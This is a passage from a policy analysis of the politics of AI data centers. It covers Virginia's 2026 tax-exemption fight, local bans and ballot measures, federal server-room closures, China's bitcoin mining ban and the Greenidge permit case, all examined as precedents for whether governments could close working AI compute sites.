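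Despite this dependence, the county does not welcome every new project, and it can protect its existing revenue without accepting more buildings. In March 2025, its board ended automatic zoning approval for data centers, so each new one now needs the board's permission, except for some applications already under way.

### The 2026 budget fight

Democrats controlled both chambers of the legislature in 2026, and a Democrat, Abigail Spanberger, had just become governor. On February 22 the chambers' money committees approved conflicting budgets for the two years beginning in July. The senate's version would have ended the exemption on January 1, 2027, and used the money partly for tax rebates (VPM News, 2026). The house version would have kept the exemption until 2035 for companies that stopped running their own fossil-fuel power plants, except for backup, and met clean energy targets ten years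 before Dominion Energy, a major Virginia utility, has to meet them (DLA Piper, *Virginia General Assembly proposes to eliminate sales and use tax exemption*, 2026). The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, called these conditions unattainable.

Lucas, who chaired the senate finance committee, gave other groups a reason to want repeal. By April the senate planned to spend $1.1 billion of the revenue from repeal on general programs, including education, and about $300 million on transportation. Another $324 million would go to localities and $190 million to regional needs. The total was $1.9 billion over the two-year budget, the same amount companies reported saving in fiscal 2025 alone. The amendment that ended F-22 production had similarly returned the plane's money to other parts of the military.

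House leaders and the governor replied that repeal would damage Virginia's reputation with investors and break agreements with companies. Supporters of repeal pointed out that the agreements allow the legislature to change their terms. But the auditors had warned that denying Amazon Web Services the extension could lead to a legal challenge, because the company had assumed it would get the extension when it negotiated its deal.

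The regular session ended on March 14 without a budget. Legislators returned for a special session on April 23 but left the same day without passing one. By then Lucas and Luke Torian, the Prince William County Democrat who chaired the house appropriations committee, had informally agreed to seek $1.6 billion from the industry over two years, whatever the method. That amount matches the revenue in the senate's plan, excluding the local share. The industry had offered $1.1 billion.

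Dozens of union electricians who build data centers defended the exemption at a senate committee meeting in May, according to WMRA's *Union members confront Virginia senators* (2026). Steady construction across the state mattered more to them than the small number of permanent jobs at each site. At the same meeting, the state's finance secretary read a letter from Compass Data Centers, which had dropped a project in Prince William County and blamed the legislature for making such investments unviable. A company negotiating over its taxes has a reason to make that claim, and Danica Roem, the senator who wrote the repeal amendment, noted that other developers were still trying to build in her district.

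The two sides moved further apart in June. The house dropped its environmental conditions and proposed a commission to study the industry, according to WTOP's *New House budget strips environmental standards for data centers in Va* (2026). The senate proposed a fee on pollution from data centers' generators that would raise up to $1.7 billion over two years. Lucas held public meetings around the state, and about 200 people attended the one in Manassas, according to Aton's *‘Read the damn room’* (2026). Some asked for a moratorium on new construction.

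On June 22 the senate passed a compromise by 23 votes to 16, and the house passed it by 71 to 22 (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger’s desk*). It left the exemption unchanged but added a tax on the electricity data centers use. From July, they would pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, up to a total of $600 million a year for the industry, and the state would refund anything above that. The tax expires in June 2028. It should raise a little under half of what state finance staff expect the exemption to cost over the same two years.

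Neither chamber proposed closing a data center during the negotiations. Repeal would have raised the price of equipment by 5.3 to 7 percent, a much smaller threat to a county than losing a facility and all the tax it pays. The dispute is therefore direct evidence about removing a subsidy but only indirect evidence about closing a site. County governments would probably resist a closure more strongly, though neighbors who want the noise to stop might support it. STACK Americas, a data center developer, predicted that repeal would eventually leave some operating facilities empty, but it was arguing for its own tax break. The exemption also applies to ordinary cloud computing as much as to AI.

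### Present hosts and hopeful hosts

Legislators from the counties with the most data centers were divided over the exemption, so local tax revenue alone did not determine their positions. Torian opposed repeal, while Roem, whose district covers another part of Prince William County, had sought it four years in a row and promised to try again. JJ Singh, a Democratic delegate from Ashburn, where many of Loudoun's data centers stand, called the compromise a good start. He also questioned whether the industry's growth was right for the state, according to Dogwood's *Billion-dollar data center tax break preserved in budget deal* (2026). David Marsden, a Democratic senator from neighboring Fairfax County, voted for the senate's budget but worried about the message repeal would send to other businesses.

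Officials from places that hoped to attract data centers were more united. Terry Kilgore, the House Republican leader, represents rural Wise County and said the state should keep its promises to the companies. Mark Peake, a Republican senator from Lynchburg, told colleagues his localities would gladly take the data centers. The mayor of Danville asked budget negotiators to protect a proposed STACK campus at the nearby Berry Hill site. In May, Pittsylvania County approved that project on the condition that the exemption remain. By then, local officials expected it to bring $100 billion of investment and 2,500 jobs, which are exactly the thresholds for an exemption until 2050.

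The table helps explain the difference. A county that already has data centers can expect many of them to stay, at least for a while, because their buildings and power connections are hard to replace. A county without any must compete with sites in other states, and the exemption may decide whether it gets one. Some residents of counties with data centers also live with the noise, while people in counties hoping to attract them have so far heard mainly about the promised revenue.

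A community could change its position after a project was planned there. Amazon had planned a campus in King George County, but voters elected a new county board majority, which reopened the deal in 2024. Amazon later sued. Richard Stuart, the Republican senator who became the county's attorney, had voted for the 2023 extension of the tax exemption. In April 2026 he called that "probably the worst vote I ever made" and supported repeal.

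The final roll calls add little evidence of where legislators stood on the exemption, because they were votes on the entire $207 billion budget, under threat of a government shutdown. All the senate's Democrats voted yes, including Roem and Lucas, so a yes vote cannot count as support for the exemption. Most Republican senators voted no, but some of them wanted to keep the exemption and others wanted to end it.

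### Whether the electricity tax gives the state a stake

Spanberger presented the electricity tax as a way to make the industry pay its fair share. Judging from how the tax works, it may also have given the state a financial reason to keep data centers running. Most of the state's earlier revenue from the industry came from taxes on workers' income and spending, but the new tax depends directly on whether the machines are on. A site that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year and owes about $9.6 million in tax on that electricity.

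The cap weakens this incentive. The industry reaches the $600 million limit when it uses about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average draw of roughly 6.2 gigawatts. The state returns any money above the limit, so it loses no electricity tax revenue when one site closes, provided the industry's total use stays above that level. The tax therefore gives the state little reason to defend any particular site.

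Even the full $1.2 billion is only about 0.6 percent of the two-year budget, far below the share that data centers pay in Loudoun. The state's stake could grow if legislators renew the tax and come to rely on it for permanent programs. As part of the compromise, they told a joint subcommittee to review the exemption and, by December 15, 2026, recommend ways to raise revenue directly from the industry. *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting* (Kutner, 2026) reported that Vivian Watts, who chairs the house finance committee, said at the subcommittee's October meeting, "we have leverage we never had before". If the legislature uses that leverage to remove the cap, the state will lose money whenever a data center shuts down.

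## Opposition to new data centers across the United States

By 2026 companies had built data centers in hundreds of congressional districts, but hundreds of local governments were refusing to accept more. This is the strongest evidence against comparing data centers with military bases, which nearby communities usually fought to keep when the Pentagon tried to close them. If data centers drew the same support, building them so widely would have gained the companies hundreds of defenders. The evidence has an important limit, because those bases were already open, while most of the data centers that residents opposed had not been built.

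### How widely data centers have spread

Politico's *The Data Center Boom Is Colliding With the Midterms* (2026) counted more than 2,500 operating data centers in 373 of the 435 House districts. Companies were planning or building about 1,500 more in 232 districts. The locations, current as of April 30, 2026, came mainly from Data Center Map, an industry tracker. Both district totals exceed the 218 needed for a House majority.

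The count is rough. The tracker relies partly on information companies volunteer, and it omits government-owned sites. Politico also left out facilities it could not place in a single district and counted several companies sharing one building as one facility. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* used the same tracker and found more than 3,000 data centers in operation, while Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) put the total at about 4,000.

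Many of these facilities do little AI work. Their number has grown for decades along with the internet. Only about one in seven of those now operating (580, by Axios's count) is a huge "hyperscale" site of a major technology company, and even these run ordinary cloud services as well as AI. The number of districts with substantial AI computing is therefore probably far below 373, but nobody has published a reliable count. New construction is more closely tied to AI. Axios reported that the five biggest builders would spend more than $750 billion in 2026, about three quarters of it on AI infrastructure.

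### Pauses, bans and polls

By October 7, 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had banned data centers or passed a moratorium, a temporary halt to new permits or construction, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). That is little more than 1 percent of the roughly 39,000 towns, cities and counties in the country, though most of the others had probably never received a proposal. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that most of the local moratoria were pauses while officials wrote development standards. A few places declined to pause. Aurora, Colorado, rejected a moratorium, according to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026), and Cheyenne, Wyoming, dropped a proposed one-year halt after a long public hearing, according to Stateline (2026).

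On July 14, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the order suspends most incomplete applications for state environmental permits to build or expand data centers of at least 50 megawatts. It exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care and does not affect local permits. The pause can last up to a year.

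New York had attracted few of the largest data centers (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, 2026), so Hochul risked little existing revenue. But the order could stop a lot of proposed construction. Developers had asked to connect more than 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

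Texas had far more data centers than New York, but its governor, Greg Abbott, also ordered a halt three weeks later. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) announced that regulators had to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any could move forward. In Maine, by contrast, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Mills, like the Virginia officials who hoped to attract data centers, was defending a project that had not yet produced any revenue.

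Polls suggest that the local pauses reflect a common view. In March 2026, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they would oppose the construction of AI data centers nearby. Only 53 percent said they would oppose living near a nuclear power plant, according to Stateline. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that 71 percent of Ohioans in an October Bowling Green State University poll favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. The Gallup question mentioned AI, so some opponents may dislike AI more than the building. Both questions concerned construction, and people who oppose a new data center may not want to close an existing one.

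### What voters decided

Monterey Park, California, was among the first cities to ban new data centers. Its voters approved the ban by 86 percent to 14, according to the Miami Herald's *Map Shows Where Data Center Bans Could Strike Next*.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and voted for restrictions or against development on 40 of them. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) takes these totals from Ballotpedia, an election reference site. The approved measures included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria. Others set zoning rules or required a public vote on large projects. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a consultancy that counted 45 measures, with the same single exception.

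*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters across all these contests rejected data center development. But more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, which residents are most likely to organize where a project has already angered people. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures. The results are strong evidence of opposition in those places, but they cannot show how a typical town would vote.

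The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people where Applied Digital was already building a large data center. Residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring independent reviews and public hearings for big developments. Greenwood noted that the measure would not have affected that data center. The mayor argued it would have burdened other businesses too, so the vote was not simply an endorsement of data centers.

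Four weeks later, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center that was also under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Under the plan, the city would lease the project to the developer's companies and receive payments in place of taxes. The vote was on the financing, not on whether the company could build. The only two known votes of 2026 that favored data centers both took place where construction had begun. This is consistent with support growing once a project is under way, but two votes on such unusual questions are weak evidence.

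Results for candidates are harder to interpret. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia, Maine and Texas had called for pauses. Democrats also won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996, after campaigns in which data centers' effect on power bills was a major issue. Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race. Michigan's Senate race could not have measured support for a pause, because the winner, Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, supported a local moratorium and the Republican nominee, Mike Rogers, had backed a one-year halt.

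### Few permanent jobs and widely shared costs

An average data center in Virginia takes about 50 workers to run. Communities usually lost far more jobs when a military base closed. The Pentagon's 1991 closure proposals threatened about 70,000 positions, and the commission's final list had 82 closures and realignments. If the two lists were about the same length, the average was roughly 850 positions per base, about 17 times as many as at a data center.

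The 373 districts with data centers average about seven each. At 50 workers per site, that is about 350 permanent jobs in a district of roughly 760,000 people. The true figure is probably lower, since many sites are smaller than Virginia's. The F-35 program was also spread across a large number of districts, many of which had only a little of the work.

Construction employs many more people than the finished site, with up to 1,500 workers at the peak of a project lasting 12 to 18 months. If the average workforce is half the peak, construction provides 750 to 1,125 worker-years. The finished site would take 15 to 23 years to provide as much. A community therefore gets most of the work early, and much of it may go to people who move in for the project and leave afterward.

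The burdens on residents last as long as the site runs. The price that PJM, the country's largest grid operator, pays for guaranteed power capacity rose elevenfold in a few years. Axios attributed the increase to a supply shortage and said that utilities pass the cost on to households. Data centers use little water nationally, less than 1 percent of what farms used for irrigation in 2023, but a single site can strain a local watershed. In Harwood, the leader of the campaign for stricter reviews worried about noise because an elementary school is within about a mile of the site.

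A county collects taxes from a data center inside its borders, while customers across the region may pay more for electricity. Taxpayers hardly notice their share of the cost of a military base or weapon, but a higher power bill arrives every month, and candidates can blame it on a particular industry. Rural opposition also brings together groups that normally disagree. PBS News' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* described conservative farmers and ranchers joining with environmental groups to oppose data centers over water, pollution and the loss of farmland.

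### Who still defends data centers

County governments have the most lasting reason to defend data centers because they collect revenue from them, as Loudoun County's budget shows. Building unions mainly want new projects. An opponent of New York's moratorium, quoted in 6sqft's *New York imposes nation's first one-year ban on new large data centers*, warned that tens of thousands of jobs would go to other states. Union electricians made a similar case for steady construction when they defended Virginia's tax exemption. These workers have much more to lose from a moratorium than from the closure of a finished site, which would end some maintenance and upgrade work but could also create demand for a replacement.

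High land prices give owners of suitable land a strong motive to support new data centers. Amazon, for example, paid $700 million for 188 acres in Northern Virginia that a homebuilder had assembled for $51 million. Owners who have sold their land lose nothing if the data center later closes, while those who lease it lose the rent.

Utilities normally earn a return on the lines and power plants they build, so they gain from serving large new customers. But if a customer leaves early, the utility can no longer recover from that customer the money it spent on equipment to serve it. The utility may ask its other customers to pay this stranded cost. Unless its contract protects it, a utility may therefore resist a data center's closure more strongly than it supported the original project.

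The companies and their investors have the largest direct stake. Meta owns only 20 percent of Hyperion, a campus it is building in rural Louisiana at a cost of more than $50 billion. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the rest and lease the campus to Meta. A forced closure would hurt investors who may have no other connection to Louisiana, although the arrangement also makes it easier for Meta to leave. Companies and wealthy AI investors funded a network of political groups that spent millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, but in Ruddock's view the spending achieved little.

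Members of Congress have defended data centers less firmly than their predecessors defended military bases. Politico asked ten incumbents about regulating the industry, choosing those in the competitive districts with the most data centers on the way. Six replied, and even the most supportive said consumers needed protection. Zach Nunn of Iowa, whose district had 33 data centers operating and 31 planned, praised his state's approach but said voters were right to be cautious. Every congressional and gubernatorial advertisement that one tracking firm had by then found mentioning data centers was critical of them. Members with safe seats might defend the industry more openly.

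Congress has not restricted construction either. Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* counted more than a dozen bills introduced within three months to study or limit data centers, including a moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, but gave them little chance of passing. It attributed this to the industry's campaign spending and Congress's poor record of passing AI rules, not to jobs in members' districts. Some members also consider data centers a local issue. Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican whose district has six data centers and six more planned, said, "People should not want their member of Congress deciding local zoning decisions." The failure of these bills is therefore weak evidence that geographic spread protects the industry.

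### Blocking a new site and closing an old one

The measures in the table consistently leave operating data centers alone. PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026) gives the cutoff date for New York. The online tracker *Colorado Moratoria* (2026) describes Denver's bill as it stood in April, before the city adopted it. S&P Global covers Montgomery County, Maryland. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) describes the measure on the December 8 ballot in Hollis, Maine.

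| Place | What the measure stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| New York | State permits for new or expanded sites of 50 megawatts or more | Operating sites, and projects with complete applications by July 14 |
| Texas | Projects still seeking a grid connection, until the audit ends | Sites already connected |
| Denver | New data centers until May 21, 2027 | Existing and already permitted projects |
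| Montgomery County | Projects without building permits | Projects with permits, and operating sites |
| Monterey Park | New data centers | Operating sites |
| Hollis (proposed) | New or expanded sites of at least 2,500 square feet, for 180 days | Operating sites at their present size |

*Bans and Moratoriums*, a campaign guide from the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the industry, follows the same pattern. It tells local governments that they can ban new data centers and prohibit existing ones from expanding. Of these measures, limits on expansion come closest to affecting operating sites. They could make it harder to install newer AI chips, which often need more power and cooling than the servers they replace, but they would not shut down equipment already running.

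Part of the reason is legal, since closing a lawful business invites a claim for compensation. The finances also change once a site opens, as a simplified example shows. Let *t* be what a household gains each year from a data center's taxes, and *n* what it loses through noise and higher bills. Before construction, residents may doubt that the revenue will arrive, so they count only a fraction *p* of it. After the site opens, closing it would sacrifice the whole of *t* and might add a charge *s* for power lines that nobody else will pay for. The household then follows two different rules:

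*oppose a new site if n > p × t*

*support closing an existing site if n > t + s*

Suppose *t* is $600, *p* is one half, *n* is $400 and *s* is $100. The household opposes construction because $400 is more than $300. It later opposes closure because $400 is less than $700, even though it has not changed its mind about the noise. A family next door that puts its loss at $2,000 a year would oppose construction and then favor closure. If many households are like the first one, a town could vote overwhelmingly against new data centers and still oppose closing the ones it has.

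The polls and ballots measure only the first rule. Nobody has shown how many households would meet the second, so the idea that opponents become defenders after construction is still a conjecture. It is plausible where a data center pays large taxes and residents know about them, but much less plausible where the county gave up most of that revenue to attract the project or where the site is louder than its owner promised.

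### Places that have had data centers for years

Opposition has also grown in places where data centers are long established, which suggests that tax revenue does not reliably win residents over. Axios noted that most positive stories come from communities that got their data centers well before the AI boom and have had time to see the benefits, but it also reported that support in Virginia had halved in three years. Denver already had 50 data centers when it stopped accepting new ones, and Loudoun County ended automatic zoning approval despite its dependence on data center taxes.

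These examples are evidence against the idea that familiarity makes residents want more data centers. Residents may still want to keep the revenue from existing ones, since a county can do that while refusing new buildings. Stories of satisfied communities are also a biased sample, because the places that accepted data centers early may have already been friendlier to industry. A better test would tell people near old and new sites how much their data center pays in taxes, then ask whether they would approve another and, separately, whether they would close the one they have.

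Restrictions on new construction could make operating sites harder to close. If companies cannot easily build elsewhere, each existing building with a power connection becomes more valuable to its owner, and its customers have fewer places to move their work. Local opposition can slow the growth of total compute. Axios reported that political resistance had affected at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But opposition to new sites does not reduce the compute already running, and a company that one town turns away may still build in another.

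## Computing sites that governments have tried to close

The nearest precedents for closing a working data center are three attempts to shut down simpler kinds of computing. Since 2010 US agencies have closed thousands of their own server rooms, about half of those on their lists. In 2021 China banned bitcoin mining, in which warehouses of specialized computers compete for newly issued bitcoin, but many miners carried on in secret. In 2022 New York State refused to renew the air permit of Greenidge, a power plant that ran a bitcoin mine, but Greenidge never had to stop operating.

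### The government's own server rooms

In 2009 the White House's Office of Management and Budget found that some of the government's roughly 150,000 servers were busy as little as 5 percent of the time. It started a program to close surplus data centers in February 2010, and in December 2014 Congress passed a law requiring agencies to list their data centers, plan how to consolidate them and report the savings. By August 2018 the 24 agencies in the program had closed 6,250 of the 12,166 data centers they had listed, according to GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2019).

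Most of the data centers that agencies closed were small. OMB classed a data center as "tiered" if it had a separate space, an uninterruptible power supply, its own cooling and a backup generator. Agencies had closed 547 of their 2,368 tiered centers (23 percent) and 5,703 of their 9,798 non-tiered centers (58 percent). Any room with one working server counted as a non-tiered center, so some closures may have involved little more than unplugging a machine in an office. The Agriculture and Treasury departments accounted for more than two thirds of the non-tiered closures.

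OMB also kept changing what counted as a data center, which makes progress hard to measure. The figures below are from the 2019 audit and two later GAO audits, both titled *Data Center Optimization* (2020 and 2023).

| Date | What agencies had to count | Number open |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Rooms over 500 square feet that met strict reliability standards | 2,094 |
| December 2011 | Facilities of any size | 3,133 |
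| August 2018 | Any room with at least one server providing services | 5,916 |
| October 2018, recounted in 2019 | Purpose-built, separate spaces | 2,727 |
| October 2021 | Purpose-built, separate spaces | 1,746 |

The government reported almost three times as many open data centers in 2018 as in 2010, even though it had closed more than 6,000. The 2019 definition then removed about 2,000 from the count, including 260 larger than 1,000 square feet that agencies planned to keep running. Under that definition, the count fell by 981 in three years, but agencies closed at most 440 data centers in that time: up to 286 in fiscal 2019, 96 in fiscal 2020 (according to GAO) and 58 in fiscal 2021. Reclassification probably explains most of the rest of the drop.

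OMB narrowed the definition of a data center because closing server closets had saved little and could cost more than it was worth, according to Route Fifty's *Latest data center guidance may have increased security risk, watchdog says* (2020). Representative Gerry Connolly of Virginia objected that agencies could not comply with the law "by redefining what a data center is" (MeriTalk's *GAO OMB Data Center Definition Change Creates Cyber Vulnerability*).

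Congress was therefore pressing agencies to close more data centers, although it usually resists closing military bases. Much of the documented resistance came from the agencies. The Interior Department said some of its smaller rooms were essential to its work or not worth the cost of closing. The Transportation Department wanted OMB to leave out 186 data centers in air traffic control towers. GAO did not set out to study local opposition in its audits, so they don't rule it out.

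However, host communities usually had little to lose from closures. Local governments cannot tax federal property, and closing a server room often left the building in use. The Department of Veterans Affairs closed 12 data centers in fiscal 2019 and reported no savings, because most were in buildings it still owned and maintained. The computing also continued elsewhere. The Justice Department, for example, moved one data center's work to a cloud company. Such moves give the cloud industry a reason to support consolidation.

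Agencies reported saving $6.6 billion between fiscal 2012 and 2021, though GAO did not check their figures. That averages $660 million a year, about a twentieth of what the Defense Department claims to save each year from closing bases. Part of the savings came from using the remaining servers more efficiently. A few agencies accounted for much of the total, and the Commerce Department alone reported more than half the savings for fiscal 2016 through 2018.

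### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners use computers to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds it first receives new bitcoin. Miners measure their computing power by its hash rate, the number of guesses per second. Electricity is their main running cost, so in China they gathered where it was cheap, including Sichuan, which has surplus hydropower, and coal-rich Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia.

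In May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. Provincial governments then told mines to close and power companies to stop supplying them. Provinces that had sold spare power to miners lost a customer. But Beijing appoints provincial leaders, and they had no vote they could use to block the order. In September the central government imposed a blanket ban.

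In University of Cambridge data on bitcoin mining by country, China had the largest share of the world's hash rate, though its share was already declining in the year before the crackdown (The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded*). China's hash rate fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped in September to 30.47 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second, according to the news site Forkast. By January 2022, China's share was 21.1 percent, second to the United States at 37.8 percent. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributed the return to covert mining.

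Chinese mining probably never fell to zero. The Cambridge map depends on where miners appear to connect from, and South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reported that miners seemed to have hidden behind foreign proxies until they thought it was safe to stop using them. The September jump may therefore reflect miners giving up proxies more than restarting their machines. But the crackdown did close many mines. The world's total hash rate, which researchers can estimate without knowing where miners are, fell sharply that summer and was still recovering when Cambridge took its next measurements.

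The way bitcoin pays miners gives them a strong reason to defy a ban. The network pays out a roughly fixed amount about every ten minutes, however many computers are competing. It does this by making the puzzle easier when computers leave and harder when they join. A miner who supplies *h* of a total hash rate *H* can expect *h/H* of the payout. If a ban removes a share *s* of the world's computers, the income of each remaining one changes by this factor:

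*1 / (1 − s)*

If 40 percent of a cryptocurrency's mining machines shut down, each machine still running earns 67 percent more. The higher earnings attract new miners abroad and raise the reward for staying open illegally.

Bitcoin mining continued in China four years after the ban. Bitcoin News cited an estimate by Luxor, a mining company, that China had 14 percent of the world's hash rate, or 145 exahashes per second, the third-largest share of any country. Luxor and Cambridge use different methods, and newer machines make more guesses for the same electricity, so the rise from 30 exahashes does not mean that China had almost five times as many machines. China's government has far more power over companies and provinces than Washington does, yet it could not keep the industry closed.

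### New York's refusal of a permit for Greenidge

The Greenidge power plant is in the town of Torrey, on the western shore of Seneca Lake in upstate New York. The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Decision of the Regional Director* (2024) gives its history. The plant burned coal until March 2011. A new owner converted it to natural gas and restarted it in 2017, after telling the state it would supply the grid when demand was high. The company tested bitcoin mining there in 2019, and the town authorized a full mine the next year. In the first half of 2021 the mine used 55 percent of the plant's electricity. The plant's greenhouse gas emissions in 2020 were about two and a half times their average over the previous three years.

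Greenidge's air permit ran until September 2021, and the company applied to renew it that March. On June 30, 2022, the department refused. A 2019 state law requires agencies to consider whether a permit would interfere with New York's limits on greenhouse gases, and the department concluded that this one would. It could still have approved the permit with a good enough justification, but it found that the company had not offered one. It also found that the power grid did not need the plant, partly because nobody had identified a reliability problem while the plant stood idle from 2011 to 2017.

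The Greenidge plant kept running after the refusal. Under New York law, a business that applies for renewal on time keeps its old permit until the agency makes a final decision. If the agency refuses, the permit lasts until the deadline for challenging the decision in court, or longer if a judge orders it. In November 2022 the state also began a two-year halt on air permits for fossil-fuel plants that power this kind of mining on site, but it exempted applications already filed, including Greenidge's.

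A dispute over evidence then prolonged the case. In September 2023 an administrative judge ruled that the plant's emissions conflicted with the climate law but scheduled a hearing on whether they were justified. In May 2024 a regional director of the department canceled the hearing as unnecessary and confirmed the refusal. The company sued in August. Earthjustice, whose lawyers represented the plant's opponents, reported the November ruling in *New York Supreme Court Upholds DEC's Authority to Enforce Climate Law*. The state trial court agreed that the department could refuse permits under the climate law, but it gave Greenidge another chance to submit evidence that its operation was justified. The Energy Mag's *Greenidge Renews Air Permit for New York Bitcoin Mine* (2025) described the same ruling as overturning the refusal. Both descriptions are accurate, because the court upheld the state's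 legal authority but the state still could not close the plant. Holding the hearing in 2024 might have avoided that outcome.

Greenidge and the state settled on November 7, 2025, according to the Climate Litigation Database. By then the plant had run for more than three years after the refusal and more than four years after its permit's printed expiration date. Greenidge received a new five-year permit that requires it to cut its permitted emissions by 44 percent and its actual emissions by 25 percent by 2030, according to Rochester Beacon's *DEC signs agreement with Greenidge, ends legal battle* (2025). In March 2022, before the refusal, the company had offered to cut its permitted emissions by 40 percent by the end of 2025. If both percentages start from the same limit, the state got a cut four percentage points larger but up to five years later. The state also got the cut in actual emissions,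 which matters more if the plant had been running well below its limit.

### Who defended the plant

Greenidge's announcement of the settlement included praise from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which also defended Virginia's data center tax exemption. Environmental groups condemned the settlement, according to *New York reverses course, grants Greenidge new air permit amid fierce backlash* (2025). Earthjustice's *Governor Hochul Abandons NY Climate Law and Communities in Back-Room Deal* called it "a five-year free pass to continue polluting".

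Officials' positions depended partly on whether their areas benefited from the plant. Torrey, which hosts the plant, had approved the mine. Seneca County, across the lake, shares the water and air but cannot tax the plant. Its board asked the governor to deny the permits, according to a caption in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026). The department's decision also lists six state legislators who urged it to refuse. Most represented New York City or its suburbs, far from the plant, where constituents had no local jobs or taxes at stake.

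The Greenidge case never came to a vote, so it didn't matter that one plant in one town should be easy to outvote, as distributive politics implies. Greenidge needed only a lawyer and a law that let it keep operating, which would have been enough even if no official had supported it.

### What happened after the settlement

Greenidge's mining business was failing by the summer of 2026. Mantius (2026), in *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers*, described it as "stuck in a doom loop" and reported that its parent company would have to give up control of the plant to finance a move into AI. The company renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and asked for 200 megawatts from the grid, nearly twice what the plant can generate. Misdary reported that the state would not say whether its moratorium on large data centers applied. By November the company was exploring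 a 14-megawatt AI facility, according to *What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026). That would be well below the moratorium's 50-megawatt threshold.

*Greenidge Settles Mining Hosting Arbitration for $2.8M* (2026), an AI-generated news article from Basis Desk, reports that in December the company agreed to remove 17,090 mining computers from the site to settle a dispute with the firm whose machines it had been hosting. Misdary had reported more than 20,000 computers there. If both figures are right, this private settlement will remove most of the computers from a mine that the state had been unable to close.

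The site has gone from coal to gas to bitcoin mining, and may now go to AI, because its buildings and grid connection are valuable to the next operator. Closing a bitcoin mine could therefore make room for an AI data center.

### Closure by owner, by decree and by permit

| | Federal server rooms | Chinese bitcoin mines | Greenidge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The government | Private companies and individuals | A private company |
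| Local revenue at stake | No property tax; few jobs | Power sales and taxes in some provinces | Union jobs and some local taxes |
| Legal route | Budget office instructions, later backed by a law | A central order that provinces carried out | Refusal to renew an air permit |
| Speed | 6,250 closed in eight and a half years | Many closed within months | Still open after more than three years |
| What reopened or moved | Work went to other federal sites and the cloud | Mining grew abroad and partly returned in secret | Mining continued, and the owner now plans an AI site |

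The table is weak evidence about how long each route to closure normally takes, because the three cases also differ in other ways. China and the United States have different courts and government powers. Greenidge is a single plant whose owner could afford a long legal fight, so another permit case could easily go faster.

The Greenidge case is better evidence about what happens during a dispute. The site stayed open as long as the procedure was unfinished, the same advantage that defenders of military bases had after 1977. A state that wanted closure to be the default, as it was under BRAC, would have to write that into the permit or the law beforehand, and courts might still suspend a closure while they heard the case.

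Air permits also give governments less control over most data centers than over Greenidge. A site that burns gas all day to power its computers depends on its permit, and some AI companies are building such sites. A data center that buys power from the grid typically needs an air permit only for its backup generators. Refusing to renew that permit would make the site less reliable and could drive away customers, but it would not by itself cut off the power.

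### How an AI data center differs

Closing an AI data center would cost its owner far more than closing a server room or a mine. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is expected to cost more than $50 billion, over seven times what federal agencies reported saving in ten years. If half of that pays for equipment that lasts five years, the equipment would lose about $14 million of its value every day, whether or not it was running. In a dispute as long as Greenidge's, from refusal to settlement, the loss would be almost $17 billion. An owner would spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists to keep the equipment in use for even part of that time.

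AI data centers also differ from these sites in whom they serve. The federal agencies were mostly closing rooms that served their own staff, so they could plan the move themselves. Bitcoin users hardly notice when a mine closes, because other miners do the same work. An AI data center may serve thousands of businesses and government offices, many of them in districts with no data center. If a closure interrupted their service, they would have a reason to complain to their own representatives. A site could therefore draw political support from more districts through its customers than through its jobs and taxes.

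A site's users would object less to its closure if they could move their work elsewhere, which is easier for everyday use of a model than for training. But closing a site whose work can easily move also does less to reduce total computing. Federal agencies could close thousands of computer rooms partly because other computers took over the work.

But an AI training site would be harder to hide than a bitcoin mine. Mining computers work independently and need only a modest internet connection, so an owner can scatter them among small buildings. A large training cluster concentrates its power and cooling in one place, where a utility or a satellite can detect it. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so a government that tried to ban it might have the same trouble China had with miners.

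## AI data centers on military and federal land

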